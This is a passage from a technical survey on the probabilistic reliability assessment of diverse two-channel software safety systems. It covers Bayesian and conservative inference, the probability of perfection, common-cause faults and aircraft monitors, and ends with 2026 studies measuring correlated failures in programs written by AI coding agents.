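The pair then fails on about five demands in a million. This is 20 times lower than the software channel's own pfd, which would otherwise be the limit, but over 300 times higher than if the two channels failed independently across all demands. The calculation treats failures as independent within each class, which Bishop and colleagues justify by defining the classes so that the hardware is equally likely to fail on every demand in a class.

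### Bayesian assessment of two channels

Standard confidence calculations can give more confidence in one channel than in the pair, even though the pair cannot be less reliable than that channel. This happens, for example, if testers run channel A alone on 100 demands and then the pair on 50, and see no failures. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) therefore recommends Bayesian inference, which can combine evidence about both channels and the pair.

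An assessor begins with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the pfd before testing. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed test results if that value were the true one, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior distribution, which describes what the assessor should believe after the tests.

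With two channels there are three unknown values, pfd(A), pfd(B) and pfd(AB), written here as pA, pB and pAB. If both channels failed on r₁ demands, only A on r₂, only B on r₃ and neither on r₄, the chance of these results is proportional to

pABʳ¹ × (pA − pAB)ʳ² × (pB − pAB)ʳ³ × (1 − pA − pB + pAB)ʳ⁴

The prior has to be a joint distribution over the three values. An assessor can simplify it by treating beliefs about the two channels as independent, so that learning A's pfd would not change the assessor's opinion of B's. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this is different from assuming that the channels fail independently, and that it does not determine how often they fail together.

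Treating beliefs about the two channels' pfds as independent can also be unrealistic. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the specification was poor, and that both channels have a pfd of 0.01 if it was and 0.0001 if it was not. Each channel's expected pfd is then 0.00109. Even if the channels failed independently once their pfds were known, the expected pfd of the pair would be 0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.00001. Multiplying the two expected pfds gives only about one-eighth of this value, because it ignores the chance that both channels are unreliable for the same reason.

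### What testing teaches about dependence

Littlewood and colleagues worked through an example in which long experience has established the channels' pfds as 0.001 and 0.0005. Only the pair's pfd is uncertain, with a uniform prior from 0 to 0.0005. The testers run 10,000 demands. The table compares an assessor who counts only failures of the pair with one who also counts each channel's failures.

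| Test result | Median pfd, counting pair failures only | Median pfd, counting channel failures too |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| A fails 10 times, B 5 times, never together | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |
| A fails 10 times, B 5 times, always when A fails | 0.000375 | 0.00044 |
| Neither fails | 0.00007 | 0.00042 |

When the channels fail separately, the extra information supports a better claim, because the testers have seen each channel work when the other failed. The assessor can then be 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.000245, rather than 0.00041. When all of B's failures coincide with A's, counting only pair failures makes the assessor too optimistic.

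In the last row, a perfect test result has made the assessor more pessimistic, which looks absurd. This happens because the pfds of A and B are fixed in advance. The probability that neither channel fails on a demand is 1 − pA − pB + pAB, which increases with pAB. If the channels never fail together, the probability of 10,000 clean demands is about one in 3 million. If B fails only when A does, it is about one in 22,000. Both are extremely unlikely, but the second is about 150 times more likely, so the calculation gives it more weight. In practice, a sensible assessor would conclude that the channels are better than their records suggested. Littlewood and colleagues found the same effect with a prior that allowed some uncertainty about the channels' pfds but still made a clean test almost impossible.

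A test without failures shows that the pair is unlikely to have a high pfd. But it provides almost no information about dependence, because testers can see whether failures coincide only if some occur. The method is therefore least useful for highly reliable systems, which have the greatest need for it but whose channels rarely fail in tests of practical length.

Choosing a prior for mathematical convenience can remove even this advantage. Statisticians often use Dirichlet priors for problems with several possible outcomes because they keep the calculations simple, but Littlewood and colleagues showed that with a Dirichlet prior, recording the failures of each channel never changes the assessment of the pair.

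### Using the worst prior that fits

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only the beliefs they can defend. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the claim the least support after testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates this method to robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much the results depend on the inputs. The method can treat a pair of channels as a single system.

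Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, from the way engineers developed a system, that its pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴, and wants to claim 10⁻³. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on 10⁻⁴, because a lower pfd would make a clean test more likely. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻³, the unacceptable value that is hardest to rule out. After n failure-free demands, confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻³ is

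0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.001)ⁿ]

The confidence reaches 96% after 1,000 demands and 99% after about 2,700, compared with 4,600 in the classical calculation. But if the assessor can say only that the pfd is 90% likely to be below 10⁻³ itself, the worst prior puts all the probability right next to that limit, on one side or the other. Testing can hardly distinguish the two sides, so the confidence stays at 90% however long the tests run.

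Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst prior for a claim that software will handle a given number of future demands, such as the next 46 demands with a probability of 99%. They compared a uniform prior, under which every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely, with the worst prior that only has to agree with it on the probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

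| Failures during testing | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The tenfold difference in the first row shows how much the usual result depends on the exact shape of the prior, which may be impossible to defend. But these three beliefs are very weak, since they give the pfd only one chance in 10,000 of being below 10⁻⁴. An assessor with good evidence about the development process could start from stronger beliefs.

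The comparison counts a failure even after programmers have fixed the fault. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating the repaired program as new and counting only the demands since the repair, which they describe as conservative. But Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that keeping the whole record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative. If a program fails on its 100th demand, restarting the count takes 4,702 demands in total under the uniform prior, while keeping the failure takes 9,229.

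With some sets of beliefs, a single failure permanently rules out the claim. If the top range of pfds began at 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, the worst prior after a failure would concentrate on that value as successes accumulated. A program with that pfd has only a 98.6% chance of handling 46 demands correctly, so no number of successes could justify a claim of 99%.

### Doubting that the tests are independent

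All these calculations assume that one test result does not affect the chances of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for doubt about this assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then have a probability of about 0.9999 of passing a million tests.

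One of their example assessors starts 63% confident that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴, and gives a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. Their formula gives the following levels of confidence after failure-free testing.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Conservative confidence with the doubts |
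|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative figure rises at first and then falls towards zero. Even an acceptable pfd, such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, makes a million independent successes very unlikely. The worst prior puts the 5% doubt on a system whose pfd is too high but whose results never change from one test to the next. Such a system is almost as likely to pass a million tests as one, so it eventually becomes the better explanation for the clean results. Doubts about negative correlation make no visible difference.

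Hardly any real system would behave so consistently, so the falling figures are a worst case. But ordinary testing mistakes can have much the same effect. The simulated demands may be easier than real ones, or the testers' checks may miss wrong answers. More tests of the same kind cannot expose either mistake, so an assessor has to rule them out in other ways. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that these doubts matter much less if the assessor can also justify some probability that the software has no faults.

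## Claims that rest on one channel being possibly perfect

A pair of channels can support a much stronger claim if one of them is possibly free of critical faults. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when assessors were working on Sizewell B, which had a complex primary system and a simple secondary one. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that an assessor of such a pair may multiply the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand by the probability that the simple channel has a critical fault, which is different from the probability that the simple channel fails.

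### Perfection and its probability

In this theory, a channel is perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it stays in use. A critical failure is one that matters to the safety case, such as leaving a reactor running when it should trip. A perfect channel may still break a minor requirement, for example by recording an event in the wrong format. The definition covers the whole design, not only the software, but excludes hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately.

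Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of not being perfect, or pnp. The pnp is the share of programs with a critical fault among all those that the same kind of team might have written for the job with the same methods, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 versions failed at least once, which would put the pnp of that process at about 0.78 or higher, since the six that passed all million tests may still contain faults.

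A channel with one fault that causes a failure on one demand in a billion is imperfect, although its pfd is tiny. The pnp of a development process is therefore never smaller than the average pfd of the programs it produces, and is usually much larger.

### Why this product is safe

Suppose a system has a complex channel, A, and a simple channel, B, and works if either channel works. A random demand can turn out in four ways.

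| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | system works | system works |
| A fails | system works | system may fail |

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

B either contains a critical fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the next demand is one that A gets wrong. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

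system pfd ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B)

If A has a pfd of 0.001 and B has a pnp of 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001.

The difficulty function leads to the same result. Let a(x) again be 1 where A fails and 0 elsewhere, and let θB be the difficulty function of B's process. Any program that fails on x is imperfect, so θB(x) is never greater than pnp(B). Then

P(both fail) = sum of Q(x) × a(x) × θB(x) ≤ pnp(B) × sum of Q(x) × a(x) = pnp(B) × pfd(A)

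θB never exceeds the pnp on any demand. B's expected pfd is only the average of θB, which may be far higher on the demands that A gets wrong. Suppose that A fails only when the plant restarts, which is one demand in 1,000. Of the programs that might become B, 99 in 100 are perfect and the rest fail on every restart and on no other demand. B's expected pfd is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, so multiplying the two pfds gives 10⁻⁸. The true probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times higher and equal to the bound. If the faulty programs instead failed only during maintenance, A and B would never fail together and the bound would be pessimistic.

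The bound is an average over the programs that B's developers might have written. For any actual B, the pair either never fails or fails at most as often as A. A figure of 10⁻⁵ can therefore mean a 99% chance of a pfd of zero and a 1% chance of a pfd of up to 10⁻³. A system known to have a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands, whereas the pair's chance of ever failing can't exceed B's pnp of 1%, however many demands arrive. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) had already used the probability of perfection in this way for single programs.

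### Chance in the world and doubt about the numbers

So far, the argument has taken pfd(A) and pnp(B) as known. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty about how a fair coin will land, and more information about the coin does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the probability of heads itself, which arises if the coin may be bent, and tossing the coin many times reduces it.

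The product bound deals with the aleatory part. An assessor who is unsure of the two numbers has to average their product over his or her beliefs about them, and dependence can return here, as it does with beliefs about two pfds. For example, an assessor might see one chance in ten that the engineers misunderstood the plant's safety limits, in which case A's pfd is 0.01 and B's pnp is 0.5. Otherwise, the values are 0.0001 and 0.001. The average pfd is about 0.0011 and the average pnp about 0.051, and their product is about 0.000055. The correct average of the product is 0.0005, about nine times higher.

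Littlewood and Rushby argue that only such common causes should link the two beliefs, and that the difficulty of particular demands, which makes it invalid to multiply two pfds, should not. For example, frequent failures of A on start-up demands are no reason to doubt a mechanically checked proof that B handles every demand. The argument is good when the evidence for B is a proof, but weaker when it consists of tests and reviews by people who may find start-up as confusing as A's developers did. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) accept that seeing A fail may suggest the whole problem is hard, which would lower an assessor's confidence in B.

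To handle common causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, C, which is the assessor's probability that a fault affects both channels. They assume that if such a fault exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd(A) × pnp(B)

where the pfd and pnp are now the assessor's average values in the absence of such a fault. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the pfd and 10⁻² for the pnp, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a pair like Sizewell B's, this would be five times better than relying on the secondary system's required pfd of 10⁻⁴ alone, though 200 times worse than multiplying the two required pfds.

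| C | pfd(A) | pnp(B) | Bound on the system's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even large improvements to both channels hardly help once C, the probability of a common fault, dominates. Littlewood and Rushby thought an assessor could plausibly put C as low as 10⁻⁷, because the channels share only the few critical requirements on which the whole safety case rests. They chose 10⁻⁵, in line with British claim limits, so that C would also cover any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

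That choice is the weakest step in the argument. Taken literally, a C of 10⁻⁵ means that the assessor is 99.999% sure that nobody misunderstood the critical requirements. The argument also makes the very pessimistic assumption that a common fault defeats the system on every demand, which partly offsets this confidence. A 1% chance of a misunderstanding that disables both channels on one demand in 1,000 would also add 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure on demand. Even with this allowance, the assessor who saw a 10% chance of a misunderstanding would need a C of about 0.0005. Littlewood and Rushby admit that C "presents great difficulty for an assessor".

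### False alarms

Adding a channel that can shut down a reactor also adds a possible source of needless shutdowns. A claim that the channel may be perfect must therefore address missed demands and needless shutdowns separately. For example, a channel that never acts causes no needless shutdowns but misses every demand.

A missed demand can happen only when a demand arises, perhaps once a year in a reactor, whereas a false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore work with rates. If d is the rate of demands, the rate of missed demands is at most d × (C + pfd(A) × pnp(B)). The rate of false alarms added by B is the probability that B is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect B would raise them. If an imperfect B would trip the reactor needlessly once in five years, and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, it adds one false alarm per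 century on average. Multiplying the assessor's average values for the two quantities assumes that the assessor's beliefs about them are independent, which Littlewood and Rushby find plausible but do not prove.

To decide whether the second channel is worth having, they multiply each failure rate by the cost of that kind of failure and add the results. Rare demands don't reduce the false-alarm terms, so a needless trip must either cost little or be very unlikely.

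### A simple monitor for a complex channel

Many aircraft functions have no safe state that a second channel could trigger. In a monitored architecture, a complex operational channel performs the function, and a simple monitor raises an alarm if the channel breaks a safety rule. Other systems then ignore the channel's output and something else takes over. The monitor turns a dangerous output into a loss of function, so the arrangement suits only aircraft with another way to perform that function. Elektra's safety bag does a similar job for railway signals.

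The operational channel runs continuously, so it has a failure rate instead of a pfd. The proof is otherwise the same: a violation goes undetected only if the operational channel commits it and the monitor is imperfect. This gives

undetected violations per hour ≤ M + (failure rate of the operational channel) × pnp(monitor)

M covers mechanisms that both channels use, such as sensors. If the operational channel breaks a safety rule once in a million hours and the monitor's pnp is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a shared sensor misleads both channels once in 100 million hours, M is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the product. The formula supports the aviation guideline that lets a developer combine a level C operational channel with a level A monitor, but only if M is small.

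The monitor's developers can prove that it checks a rule correctly, or generate its code automatically from a formal statement of the rule, but the rule itself can still be flawed. Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents on Airbus aircraft in which the rule was at fault.

On 8 February 2005, an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthiest was responsible for sending the commands. Both had known faults, and the one chosen could not transmit. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. Wrongly treating the chosen computer as healthy therefore disabled both the fuel system and its monitor. Littlewood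 and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning.

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines A300 was in a series of stalls when an automatic reset blanked its cockpit displays, just when the pilots most needed them. A monitor had triggered the reset because it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a fault in the data link, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so it could have been perfect with respect to that rule.

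How well a rule matches the danger varies from one situation to another. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the match as a matter of reliability, to which perfection does not apply. They recommend taking the rules from the system's safety case, because software requirements describe tasks more often than dangers, and the software usually meets them anyway. They also argue that the operational channel and the monitor then differ enough for the assessor to drop C and keep only M. The A340 case makes this doubtful. They call that design unsuitable, but the conceptual mistake its two parts shared became clear only after the incident. At Learmonth, too, the mistake lay in a rule for processing sensor data.

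### Using separate beliefs about each channel

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, showed how to do without C. The assessor states beliefs about each channel separately, without having to say how they are related. An assessor might be 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two bounds, 10⁻⁷. The chance that at least one claim is false is no more than the sum of the two doubts, 5% + 5%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

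The same beliefs allow a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect, so they bound the average pfd only at about 0.05, which is too weak to be of much use. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is below 10⁻³ and B's pnp is below 0.1, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula lowers the bound to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that both numbers are at their limits.

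They also give a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an assessor who has no firm limits but is certain that the average of each belief lies below the corresponding claim. This figure is too low, because such an assessor could still believe there is a nine-in-a-million chance that both numbers equal 1, which alone contributes 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the average system pfd. The safe limit is A's average pfd, 10⁻⁵, since the pair cannot fail more often than A.

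Assessors who know that they can't simply multiply two average figures sometimes multiply pessimistic versions of them and hope that the pessimism is enough. Another result shows that, for a pfd and a pnp, adding one standard deviation to each average is always enough. If A's pfd has an average of 10⁻⁴ and a standard deviation of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and B's pnp has an average and a standard deviation of 10⁻², the system's average pfd is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻² = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

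No such rule works for two pfds, because a pessimistic pfd for each channel does not show how often both fail together. In a separate paper on two fallible channels, Littlewood and Povyakalo ask the assessor to estimate the probability that the failures are "not worse than independence". Knight and Leveson's results give little reason to set that probability high.

### Nearly perfect channels

Testing can support a claim of low pfd much better than a claim of low pnp, because a program may pass every test either by being perfect or by having an extremely small pfd. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, studied how failure-free operation should change an assessor's confidence in perfection. If the assessor has only limited prior beliefs, then in the worst case this confidence does not rise even after infinitely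 many successful tests.

In 2017 Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with quasi-perfection, meaning a pfd no greater than a small number ε. If B is quasi-perfect, the pair fails with probability at most ε, and if not, the earlier argument applies. With p for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, this gives

system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − p) + pfd(A) × p

Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's bound. A reactor that needs protection twice a year makes about 100 demands in 50 years, so a channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. But a system claim much below 10⁻⁴ needs an ε smaller than 10⁻⁴.

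Their numerical example uses Knight and Leveson's data. At least 22% of the possible programs are perfect, and at most about 7% have a pfd above 0.0014. With an ε of 10⁻⁶, the upper limits on the two probabilities change as follows.

| Failure-free tests | Not perfect | Not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.760 | 0.0001 |

The tests quickly rule out the worst programs, but ruling out a program whose pfd is just above ε takes well over 1/ε tests. At Sizewell B's five minutes per test, ten million tests would take 95 years. Quasi-perfection therefore solves the theoretical problem, but establishing a very small ε by testing alone remains impractical.

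A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that assessors who cannot fully describe their beliefs would be more willing to state a few percentages, since the legal consequences of a mistake are the same. Zhao and colleagues replied that stating a few percentages is still much easier, and that an assessor who can't do even that should decline to make a claim.

### When tests contradict the pessimistic assumption

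A more serious objection is to the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Popov (2021) points out in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* that this assumption makes B either perfect or no better than A. Few engineers would believe this of a simple channel that experts had checked carefully.

The assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does is pessimistic about the next demand, but it can be far too optimistic when used to learn from tests. Suppose that A fails once during testing and B handles the same demand correctly. Under the assumption, this single success proves that B is perfect and the system can never fail.

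Popov proves that the assumption still gives a pessimistic result if neither channel fails in testing, but that this is not guaranteed once a channel has failed. If B fails, it is not perfect, even if A handled the demand and the system worked. An assessor who records only system failures may miss this. Littlewood and Rushby's bound remains sound if the assessor first works out beliefs about A and B without the assumption, and uses the assumption only in the last step, to predict the chance of failure on the next demand.

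### Where a pnp could come from

As evidence that a channel may be perfect, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that captures the critical requirements, a mechanically checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. They consider a pnp between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody had experience of assessing a pnp. If the final assessment finds a fault, they would discard the channel and start again, because a claim that the repaired program is perfect would no longer be believable.

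A channel that has been proved correct can still be wrong. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists unsound proof tools, misunderstood requirements, and wrong or incomplete specifications as possible causes. Misunderstood requirements belong in C because they can affect both channels. The others belong in the pnp, and assessors would have to judge how likely each one is.

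*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers another possible source of evidence, the operating experience of similar systems. Even if every earlier system were known to be perfect, an assessor would need about 300 of them to be 95% confident that the process has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) below 10⁻², and about 30,000 for 10⁻⁴. In practice, the assessor would know only that those systems had not failed yet.

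The difficulty is smaller when an assessor wants to know whether a single program will run for its whole life without failing. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence that a program has no faults with evidence about how often it would fail if it has any. For example, if a program is 90% likely to be perfect and otherwise has a pfd of 10⁻³, it has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of demands without failing, and 1,000 successful demands raise this to about 96%.

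Standards for critical software call for reviews, tests and analysis meant to leave no faults, so Littlewood and Rushby see compliance as evidence of perfection. The strength of that evidence remains an empirical question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) to check whether confidence gained from following standards leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. Measuring failures in finished critical systems would not answer the question, because these systems are expected to show none.

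## Programs written by AI models: the experiment repeated

The cost of writing several versions kept N-version programming out of most software. Large language models, which write text and code on request, have removed most of that cost. A developer can give one specification to several models and soon have several complete programs. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) told a mailing list of safety engineers about a project that had produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification. He concluded that the difficulty had moved from the code to the specification.

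Versions written by AI models are useful only if they fail on different demands. They might, because companies train their models differently and a user can ask for different languages or methods. But the models learn from much of the same public code and may pick up the same mistakes from it. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, avoided the question by generating variants of existing code and checking that each was equivalent to it. Such variants can protect against a compiler bug, which may affect one variant and not another, but they all contain any mistake in the original.

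Three studies published in June and July 2026 measured how often AI-written versions fail together.

### The 1986 specification, given to AI agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model with a "harness", software that lets the model edit files, run its code and correct it. The experiment covered 69 combinations of five harnesses, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent at the time.

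Each agent received the same material as the students, including the specification word for word, and wrote one program. Ron and colleagues also kept the acceptance test of 200 random cases, the million test inputs and the strict definition of failure. A new Python reference program, which had passed 82 tests of its own, supplied the right answers.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed. Of the rest, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced a program that crashed, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

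The table compares the results with those of the student programs. The figures for pairs, and for the students' triples, come from the published failure counts.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million tests, average version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
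| The same, expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Most versions failing on one test | 8 | 18 |
| Failures per million, average pair (1-out-of-2) | 13 | 57 |
| Failures per million, average triple (2-out-of-3) | 37 | 131 |

The 429 coincident failures are 29.2 standard deviations above the expected 115, so chance cannot explain the excess. The AI programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, and more than half never failed. Yet the average triple of AI programs failed over three times as often as that of student programs.

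### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the shared failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, both of which involve fitting three points inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle is centred on (5, 0) and has a radius of 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

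The overlap between failures can be worked out from the paper's summary figures. Sixteen versions failed on an identical set of 419 inputs. Two more failed on those 419 and on others, for totals of 969 and 10,469 inputs. One version failed alone on 435 inputs, two shared 10 failures, and the remaining 27 never failed. This pattern reproduces the published averages for single versions and triples, the 429 coincident failures and the number expected under independence, and the 11,844 of 17,296 triples that never failed. The 419 inputs are almost certainly those on which the circle mistake changes a result.

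Programs in different languages and from different harnesses made the mistake. Ron and colleagues found 81 pairs of programs in different languages that failed on exactly the same inputs. The coincident failures they expected within each language are consistent with 8 of the 17 Rust programs, 5 of the 18 Python programs and 5 of the 13 Pascal programs making the mistake. A vote among three programs, one from each language, would therefore fail about 133 times in a million, no better than the 131 for triples in general. Only the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex harness had no failures.

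Ron and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the circle mistake less well than it fits two other conditions, both about the angle formed by three points. The specification leaves unclear whether a program should use the angle inside the corner or the one outside it. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the comparison routine rounds, and some programs disagreed with the reference when an angle lay almost exactly on the limit. The four students who compared cosines in 1986 had trouble with the same routine. In the circle mistake, the question of whether three points fit inside a circle was clear, but many of the agents used the wrong geometry to answer it. A clearer specification could still have prevented this, for example by warning that the circle need not pass through all the points.

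### What the vote gained

Most of the fall from 387 failures to 131 comes from a single bad program, though Ron and colleagues call the fall the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Of the average of 387 failures, about 230 occurred on inputs where only one version failed, and about 157 on the 419 shared inputs. Voting masks every failure made by only one version. Over nine-tenths of these came from a single Python program that failed 10,469 times. On the shared inputs, voting reduces the average only from 157 to 131.

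Without that program, the average version fails 173 times in a million and the average triple 123 times, an improvement of 1.4 times instead of 3. The student data also depended on one bad version, but removing it still left an improvement of 11 times. Removing the worst AI program also lowers the number of coincidences expected by chance from 115 to 31, so the 429 observed are about 14 times the expected number, compared with 3.7 times in the published result.

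Whether to leave the program out depends on how carefully a buyer would test. A longer acceptance test would almost certainly have caught it, as it would have caught the worst student program. The circle mistake is much harder to find by testing. A program with it passes 200 tests 92% of the time, and finding it with 99% probability takes about 11,000 tests.

The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why voting did so little about the circle mistake. On the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions fail, so the difficulty θ is about 0.375. Most triples of versions contain at least one wrong version, and 31% contain two or three, which makes the majority wrong. With five versions, the majority would still be wrong 27% of the time. A vote among all 48 would have been right on every input, because the wrong versions never formed a majority. Almost half of the Rust programs made the mistake, so they are closer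 to the point where voting stops helping.

The same programs would do better in testing than in a vote. Of the 5,406 triples that fail because of the circle mistake, 4,590 contain one correct version. That version is outvoted on the 419 inputs, but in back-to-back testing its disagreement with the other two would alert testers to a fault if the test inputs included at least one of the 419.

The experiment covers one small problem. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination, so they could not separate the effect of a model from chance. The specification has been in print since the 1980s, so some models may have seen solutions to it during training, which could have helped them reach a right answer or led several of them to the same wrong one.

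### 224 contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many problems and few tests for each. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three styles of request. The requests either simply asked for a program, told the model to reason step by step, or asked for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs for each combination of model, language and style, or 900 per problem.

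Nogueira and colleagues chose the 224 problems from a set of 1,651. They removed problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, since these give little information about shared mistakes, and problems that needed only short programs. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They included only programs that passed three basic tests, which excluded 41% of them.

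The researchers scored each pair of faulty programs by how many failures they shared. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share an average of F₁ × F₂ / T failures by chance. The score is the actual number minus this average, in standard deviations. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, the average is 0.9, and a pair that shares all three failures scores 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About two-thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, but the average scores exaggerate the difference because a longer list of tests allows higher scores. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum score, √(T − 1) for T tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 21. As fractions of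 these maximums, the averages are about 0.68 and 0.77.

Jones gives a related example from a single program, a C compiler written by a language model. It worked very well on correct C code, which makes up most of the C code models see in training, and very badly on code with errors.

To measure the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues counted a system as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. On average, one program was correct on 88% of problems, three voting programs on 90% and five on 91%. If the programs had failed independently, five would have reached about 95%. The table shows the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent.

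| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one style of request | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Mixing models, languages or styles brought the share to 0.44 in each case, so mixing models made the most difference. Asking one model for an unconventional solution hardly helped. The style of request also barely changed how similar the programs looked, but two C++ programs from the same model were much more alike than two from different models.

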